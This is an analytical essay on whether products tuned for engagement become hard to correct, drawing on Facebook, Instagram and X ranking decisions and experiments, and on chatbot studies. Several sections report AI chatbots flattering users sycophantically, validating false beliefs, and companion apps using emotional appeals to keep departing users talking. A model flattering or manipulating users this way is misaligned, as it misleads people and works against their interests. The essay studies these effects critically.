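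Facebook took even longer to fix the weight it gave to angry reactions, but engagement seems to have had less to do with the delay. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 the ranking formula counted each emoji reaction as five likes, later four. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the article's framing singled out anger when all the new reactions got the extra weight. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. That July, staff began circulating proposals to cut the weight. Facebook dropped a worldwide version at the last minute, and one employee later explained that the company had chosen to be cautious rather than treat some emotions differently from others.

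In September 2020 Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on the site did not change. Angry reactions had never contributed much to the total. There were 429 million a week, against 63 billion likes, so even at four points each they produced less than 3% as many points as likes did. Facebook had left this fault in place for more than a year after its own staff confirmed it.

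In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders. The documents are a partial record, since Frances Haugen, a former employee, supplied them and reporters chose what to quote. Press coverage of the internal studies was not comprehensive, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper on the related disclosures about teenagers. Because the company tests so many changes, a few disputed decisions also can't show how often concern about engagement blocks a fix. To find that out, a researcher would need a list of all proposed fixes, including the ones nobody argued about.

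### The break reminder that teenagers had to switch on

US lawsuits over social media and children have put more internal decisions on record, including one about Instagram's Take a Break, a message that suggests a pause after a long session. Instagram introduced it in 2021, but teenagers had to switch it on themselves. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, told a jury in Oakland, California, that his team had argued for switching it on automatically for younger teens. Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* quotes him as saying the team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". The core metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products.

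Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026) reports Volichenko's estimate that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users used the tool. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that an internal document gave a figure of 1.8% at one point. A blog post by Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had mentioned only that more than 90% of those who used the tool kept it on.

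Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers in late 2024, after the team had been refused for well over a year and the states had sued. Mosseri testified that he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner, but that it was one of many safety measures and none would solve the problem alone.

Switching on the reminder would not have made anyone lose their photos or contacts, and a teenager who disliked it could have turned it off. Volichenko's explanation, in testimony reported by Stanciuc, was that staff feared large declines in the metrics because several levels of leadership would have to explain them to their own superiors. Retention and engagement targets can therefore delay a correction even if users have built up no dependence. The four-step argument does not include this cause of delay, which also fits Facebook's handling of reshares.

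Other exhibits show that Meta closely tracked which users returned. According to one memo, described in Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, the chance that an 11-year-old would come back to Instagram was four times the figure for rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. A Meta researcher wrote to a colleague that directives from the top aimed at "making sure people keep coming back for more", according to CalMatters' *‘We’re basically pushers’*.

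Lawyers pick exhibits that help their side, and Meta disputes what these exhibits mean. Its lawyer told the Oakland jury that employees sometimes used "loose" language in private, as Outlook India's *Did Meta Design Instagram To Hook Children?* reports. That jury never reached a verdict because Meta settled with the states in August 2026, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In March, a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent in a separate case and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta has appealed, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. Neither the settlement nor the verdict shows how often Meta rejected a safety measure to protect its metrics.

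### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was very sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI withdrew it within days and then published an unusually detailed explanation.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model to produce answers that score well on a weighted set of signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For the update it examines, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

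Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, so it had to weigh this vague objection against the favourable results. It released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by that April. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to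 it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

In both accounts, favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI emphasises thumbs ratings during training. It says its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, but does not say that users returned to this version more often. If the four employees are right, ratings made the model more flattering, and return rates then helped it beat the other candidates.

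Neither account gives the size of the difference in how often people returned, so we can't tell how much it influenced the decision. It is also unclear whether flattery caused the difference, since the update was meant to improve coding, science and memory too. Separating these effects requires a controlled experiment.

### What the fast rollback shows about entrenchment

OpenAI spent the first two days after the release watching feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. So a company can correct a very widely used AI product in days, even when this means giving up a version that did better on user return in testing. This is evidence against the view that selecting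 for retention always makes a product hard to correct.

The rollback of HH is a weak test of entrenchment because the general public had used HH for only about three days, so they had little time to build habits or grow attached to it. The previous version was also ready to use, and ChatGPT's most vocal users were demanding the change. The retirement of GPT-4o is a better test because people had used it for much longer.

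The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a late March update that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. New users would have lost those gains too, so the correction was limited mainly by the loss of those gains rather than by the disruption of switching existing users to another version.

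A less validating model, GPT-5, became the default in August. Some users found it colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who could see the message, he warned that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had faced and complained that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

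Both new sign-ups and returning users count towards that goal, so it is not strictly a retention target. OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement". In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and that ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again. Users can now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". Hill and Valentino-DeVries see this as another way to keep people coming back, but their reporting does not establish whether OpenAI would have made the change without the pressure to grow.

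## Experiments on recommender feeds and social networks

Outside researchers have run randomized experiments on how much app use reflects habit or social pressure, and on what happens when users lose a ranking algorithm. Several of these experiments measure part of transition cost, but none measures all of it.

### Habit and temptation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recorded the phone use of about 2,000 American adults for 15 weeks in 2020, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three of those weeks, they paid a random group $2.50 for every hour each person cut from their use of these apps.

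While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. The gap was still 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. The remaining gap suggests that habit plays a part in how much people use the apps. But habit explains only some of that use, because about four-fifths of the reduction had disappeared within six weeks.

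Cutting back doesn't seem to have hurt the paid group, who reported slightly higher well-being, mainly because they concentrated better. But they still spent almost an hour and a half a day on the apps and could choose which minutes to give up, so losing an app altogether might have felt worse.

The paid group learned about the payments three weeks before they began. Someone who wanted to make the later cut easier would have started using less straight away. Participants correctly predicted that cutting back would have lasting effects, yet their early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for habit. People may therefore develop dependence they could have foreseen.

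In a separate randomization, some participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Nobody paid them to use it, but their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, and 78% still had limits that constrained them in the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. So a company's retention figures include some visits that users would pay to prevent.

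Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction*, using both treatments, that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no self-control problems. Temptation accounts for 22 of those minutes. The other 26 come from habit, because giving in today makes the app more attractive tomorrow. Only the habit part depends on past use, since a newcomer would face the temptation too. The estimated total reduction is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

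The 31% estimate depends on modelling assumptions, such as a straight-line relationship between price and use. The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads early in the pandemic, with an average age of 34. Short-video feeds have spread widely since then. The experiment didn't vary the ranking algorithms, so it can't show whether they caused the habits.

### Networks that users would pay to be rid of

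A student may keep an app mainly because everyone else on campus has it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked US college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main samples, from the summer of 2023, included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. For each of a series of cash offers, students chose whether to take the money or keep the account, knowing that their choice might be carried out.

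The students then answered again for a large study at their own university. In one version, the researchers would already have offered every other participating student money to quit. In another, one student's decision would deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including that student's own.

| Average payment that users wanted | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit alone | $55 | $47 |
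| To quit after all other participants had received an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| For all participants to quit, themselves included | −$24 | −$6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform alone but would have paid an average of $24 for everyone to leave together. Some 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something for a joint exit. Including students who didn't use TikTok raises the average amount people would pay for a joint exit from it to $43.

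The two answers are consistent if being off TikTok is unpleasant while others are still on it. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one without it is worth −$79. The $55 difference is what a student wants to be paid for quitting while everyone else stays. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Standard models of network effects leave out this harm to non-users.

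To test whether the unusual question had produced the negative numbers, Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. Those users wanted a substantial payment for everyone to lose the apps, which suggests that the question itself does not produce negative answers.

Selection is a more serious problem. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The joint exit was also somewhat hypothetical. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Participants who thought this more likely gave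 more negative valuations, so disbelief probably didn't cause the result.

Adding up the payment each user would demand to quit while others stay can therefore greatly overstate what users would lose if an authority withdrew the whole network. This matters for laws such as the US law against TikTok, although four weeks without an app on one campus is a much smaller change than a permanent national ban.

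### What engagement ranking shows and what users want

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. They collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user first, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

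The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological selection (−0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. If a company used lost engagement to estimate how much users would miss such a feed, its estimate would probably be too high, at least for political content.

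The ranked tweets made readers feel a little happier, but also sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier. Milli and colleagues had expected the tweets to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back.

Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, largely by removing tweets from the other political side. This could leave people hearing mostly from those they agree with. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to rearrange, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Because the study covers a single point in time, it can't show whether people would return more or less often to a feed that followed their stated wishes.

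### Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. The study lasted three months around the 2020 US election. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* dates the data to September through December.

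Without ranking, people spent substantially less time on both platforms and did less there. Ranking was therefore holding their attention, and a company that gave it up would lose engagement. The result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the value ranking provided and how much came from the switch itself.

Users with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

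A shorter experiment on Twitter, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), gave each participant one week on the ranked feed and one week on the chronological feed. It also found that changing the algorithm affected people's behaviour more than their perceptions.

These results could mean that ranking has little influence on what people think, or that it influenced them years earlier in a way that removing it does not undo. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can't distinguish between these explanations.

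### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. "For you", the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used this choice to test the effects of switching from each feed to the other, without the company's help.

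The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users through the polling firm YouGov who completed surveys before and after the experiment. At the start, 3,759 used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September, so about half of each original group had to switch. In the final survey, 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

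| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Algorithm turned on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

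Turning the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative, bringing them close to those of people who had been using it all along. For example, they became more critical of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these outcomes. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

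A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the effects differ, but the published estimates allow a rough check of whether turning the algorithm off reversed the effect of turning it on. On a combined index of political attitudes, turning it on moved people 0.124 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Turning it off moved people 0.017 in the same direction, instead of 0.124 back. If turning it off fully reversed the effect, chance would produce a discrepancy this large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

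Switching the algorithm on and off had unequal political effects, but there is weaker evidence that its effects on engagement were unequal. Switching it on raised engagement by 0.140 standard deviations, and switching it off lowered engagement by 0.055. If the two effects were equal in size, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five.

### Followed accounts that outlast the algorithm

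Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed conservative posts more often than the chronological feed did. It also showed more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Users who saw activists they liked could follow them, and those activists' posts would then appear in the chronological feed too.

The lists of followed accounts collected for 2,387 participants fit this explanation. People who turned the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, whereas people who turned it off followed much the same types of account as those who kept it on.

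The most direct evidence comes from a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds, regardless of which one they were using. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher than in the chronological feeds of those who had never switched to it. If these users had then turned the algorithm off, it would still have influenced what they saw. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points), and only 599 people ran the extension at the end.

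It is less certain whether the change in *opinions* would also have lasted, because nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and later off. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from people who already used the algorithm when the study began. Compared with them, users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more active on X. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but users who wanted more control over their feed might also react differently to new content. A cleaner test would turn the algorithm on for chronological users and, after seven weeks, turn it off again for a random half.

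The experiment also can't show how much of the lasting effect on opinions came through followed accounts, because the researchers did not assign those accounts at random. The political effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The experiment covered one platform during one summer, and another owner's algorithm might promote different content or have fewer lasting effects.

Even with these limits, the result adds to the four-step argument, because this correction was weak even though it barely disrupted users. They only had to change tabs to turn off X's algorithm, and their engagement barely fell. The correction was weak because the algorithm had already changed which accounts users followed, and the replacement feed draws on those accounts. X could undo more of the effect by deleting every follow that began with a recommendation, but users would then lose accounts they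 had chosen and perhaps valued, which would be a transition cost.

### Why individual opt-outs can mislead

In all of the feed experiments, a few people got a different feed while most of the platform stayed the same. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes a very long trial of this kind, in which Twitter had kept a random 1% of accounts as a control group for its ranked timeline since June 2016. Even after years, such a trial can't show effects that would occur only if everyone's feed changed.

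Experiments in which individual users opt out of ranking don't measure how ranking affects the people who post. A user who opts out still reads posts by people who want the algorithm to promote them, as publishers and political parties did after Facebook changed its feed in 2018. Milli and colleagues note that ranking may change what people write, and therefore what appears in a chronological feed. If a platform dropped ranking for everyone, people would no longer have an incentive to write for the algorithm, and the content might improve in ways that these experiments can't detect.

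*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to a chronological feed and finds that engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly over the accounts people already follow. Less prominent users might post more if more people responded to them, while the most prominent users might post less.

Use of the platform could also fall further than a small trial suggests. Suppose that a chronological feed makes one person spend 10 minutes a day less on a platform, and that each minute by which everyone else cuts back reduces that person's use by a further 0.3 minutes, since there is less to read and reply to. If everyone's feed changes, the total fall *x* satisfies

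*x* = 10 + 0.3*x*,

which gives about 14.3 minutes. A trial on a few users would find only the 10. The 0.3 is invented, but Allcott and colleagues make the same point about their own estimates, which leave out any effect of one person's use on another's.

A larger fall in use does not necessarily harm users more. On the campuses that Bursztyn and colleagues studied, the average TikTok user was worse off leaving the platform alone but better off leaving together with other students. Similarly, someone who tries a less absorbing feed may feel left out of conversations with friends who keep the old one, but would not if those friends switched too. A company that tests a correction only on individual users could therefore underestimate how much engagement it would lose by correcting the feed for everyone, and overestimate the harm to users.

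Voluntary opt-outs are even harder to interpret, because people who opt out differ from those who keep the default. A platform could learn more by changing the feed for everyone in some randomly chosen communities, such as towns or universities, but not others. Friends and local publishers would then adapt to the new feed together, though publishers with a national audience would still write for the old algorithm.

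## Experiments on chatbots that people come to rely on

Tuning a chatbot for engagement could make it hard to correct if the tuning leads people to return more often or rely on it more, and that reliance then leads them to prefer a version that needs correcting. Companies have run live tests of this tuning, while academic researchers have mostly studied which versions people prefer and how a month of use affects them.

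### Tuning replies to bring users back

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned these chatbots for engagement and then measured retention, which few companies have done in public. The company did not change the underlying language model, but added a much smaller model that scored its replies. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

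The engineers trained three versions of the scoring model on records of earlier chats, each to predict something different about the user's next step. They gave each version to a separate group of new users, gave another group the chatbot without scoring, and followed everyone for 30 days. The company's retention tests used groups of about 10,000 users.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
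|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and Chai did not publish the retention rate it started from. If 10 in 100 new users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, the best version would have kept 13.

In Chai's other tests, conversation length rose by as much as 70%. The paper's summary attributes the gain in retention to longer conversations, but in the 30-day test, the version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least.

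The test shows that tuning can make people return to a chatbot, but not that it made them dependent. A reply that users don't want to replace is probably just a better reply, and the 2023 model was very small by today's standards, with plenty of room for improvement. The paper also leaves some figures blank, so its numbers are best treated as approximate.

Two years later, Meta went further and trained its assistant on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "love" reaction, a heart that users give to about one reply in a thousand. They chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained two versions of the assistant, one with a small weight on predicted hearts and one with a larger weight, alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and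 safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

The light version received 9.7% more hearts than the ordinary assistant, and the heavier one received 28% more, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Most of the gain came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The training also lowered helpfulness scores, by 4% in the light version and 16% in the heavier one, and both versions did worse on safety.

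The training also made the assistant say goodbye when nobody was leaving, because users often give a heart to a friendly farewell. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the heavier version, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta had chosen hearts as a signal associated with retention, but training on them made the chatbot more likely to try to end conversations. Han and colleagues do not report whether more users came back. The association between hearts and retention is only a correlation, since people who like a chatbot from the outset will both give hearts and return.

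Meta's scoring model could also hinder later corrections. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the model, together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to stop releases that would earn fewer hearts. But the model sometimes gives justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom like being refused. A safety fix that made the assistant refuse more requests would therefore be at a disadvantage in this check, even if no user had come to depend on the old version.

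### Holding on to people who are leaving

Many people say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye contained an emotional appeal, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none.

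Flourish shows that a companion app can operate without such appeals. The audit can't show whether the other companies included them on purpose. Users create Character.ai's characters, for instance, and a language model trained on a lot of fiction may act like a clingy companion without being told to.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the appeals work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. Those whose chatbot instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Four other appeals, including pleading and a role-played grab at the user's arm, had smaller effects in the same direction.

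Curiosity explained much of the strongest effect, and anger explained part of the extra messages under all five appeals, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app. A company that judged the tactics by minutes of use would keep them, but it might drop them if it measured how many users remained after some months. Along with Chai's figures on conversation length, this is a reason not to treat engagement and retention as interchangeable. Selecting for retention could also remove some manipulative features, if the test runs long enough.

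### Preferring the flattering version

OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but milder flattery is common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by readers. The models took the writer's side in 51% of these. The tests date from 2025, and newer models may flatter less.

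Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. (Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of them, with 1,604 participants, in a preprint of the same title.) In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

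People who talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Flattery shifted judgements even more in the other two experiments, where participants read about somebody else's conflict and imagined themselves in it.

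Telling people that advice came from an AI did not protect them from its flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a text came from a human and others that the same text came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery changed their view of the conflict just as much.

These figures may overstate the preference for flattery, because the other chatbot criticized what people had done, and some of them may have disliked being told off. A tactful chatbot that raised the other person's point of view might lose much less goodwill. The researchers also asked people what they would do after only one conversation, and did not measure whether they came back.

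The more important limit for the argument about dependence is that every participant was using the chatbot for the first time, so they preferred the flattering version before they had come to rely on it. A developer might therefore hesitate to remove flattery even from a product that nobody depends on yet. A single conversation can't show whether long use strengthens this preference.

Ratings from real users show a similar preference. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and two colleagues, a team that includes two Anthropic researchers, used an AI classifier to search conversations with Claude for three risks: that the user might come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not their own, or act against their own values. In typical cases, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution, declared a partner toxic, or wrote a message to an ex-partner that the user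 seemed to send word for word.

The researchers applied the classifier to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. But ratings fell well below average when users had apparently acted on the advice or adopted the judgement, often with signs of regret. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, since someone who holds a false belief doesn't know there is anything to regret.

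Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the result suggests that a developer who trained only on immediate ratings would reward some of the behaviour that most needs correcting.

In practice developers train on more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies to guide a chatbot's training. Anthropic had built this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answers. These were about as risky as answers picked without it. A broader training target therefore seems to prevent most of the increase in risky answers that raw ratings would cause, but it does not make the chatbot's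 answers safer.

### What a month of use does

Two randomized trials followed people for four weeks. In one, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The team randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

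The clearest randomized result is that a more engaging design led to more use. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Part of the gap between text and voice may exist only because listening takes longer than reading.

More use did not clearly lead to more dependence. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, the neutral-voice group ended 0.07 points below the text group, and the expressive-voice group 0.11 points below. These estimates compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot affected that time, so they would miss any dependence the expressive voice caused by making people talk for longer. The differences are also small, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

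The same trial also found a more alarming correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk to the chatbot for longer. Nobody went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, which means any attachment formed during that week would count as part of the starting point.

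Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, that varied how much the chatbot encouraged users to bond with it. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity, which participants could not easily override with instructions. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

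In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions lost some of their appeal while people got used to the cold ones. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate the warm versions' advantage almost threefold. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful, and using them for a month did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

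However, people with warm versions showed more attachment. Averaged over the month, they felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they finished the trial about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, the warm versions made no clear difference to that interest a month later. Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern in the month-long group as wanting something more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person shows this pattern.

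This is the best evidence so far that using a chatbot can itself increase demand for its questionable features. It has three weaknesses as evidence about correction:

- Nobody in the trial moved from a warm version to a cold one. We don't know whether people who had spent a month with the warm version would have resisted the change more than newcomers.
- Sadness at the end of conversations grew only slightly faster with the warm versions, by a margin that was barely statistically significant.
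- Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The prospect of losing the chatbot may have caused it, whichever version they had.

Kirk and colleagues also gave some of the models memory of earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most measures of attachment. If stored memories make a chatbot hard to leave, it may be because switching to a new one means explaining everything again, rather than because memory increases attachment.

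Outside such trials, few conversations seem to show strong dependence. Anthropic applied the same classifier to about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Roughly 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment and 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence. Mild attachment and mild dependence each appeared in about 1 in 150. In severe cases, people asked what to do before almost every action and worried about message limits or losing a conversation. Some who regarded Claude as a romantic partner kept files to preserve its personality from one chat to the next.

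These figures count conversations, so they don't measure what share of users are dependent. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's support from other people had broken down. Claude may have displaced that support, or people may have turned to Claude because it was already gone. Sharma and colleagues can't show which came first, because they looked at each conversation separately and could not follow anyone over time.

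### Dependence over years

All of these experiments lasted about a month or less, so it is hard to extrapolate from their trends. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.92 points a week. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale. The growth must therefore slow down, and it could also reverse as people get bored. Four weeks of data are not enough to tell whether sadness would level off or fall.

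Some kinds of dependence also take longer to form than any of the trials lasted. A few minutes of assigned conversation a day is unlikely to make someone lose touch with friends, forget how to write a difficult letter or build a working routine around one chatbot. People who have used a chatbot for years may have done all three, but simply comparing them with new users would be misleading. Dissatisfied users leave, so those who remain would look more attached on average even if the chatbot had changed nobody.

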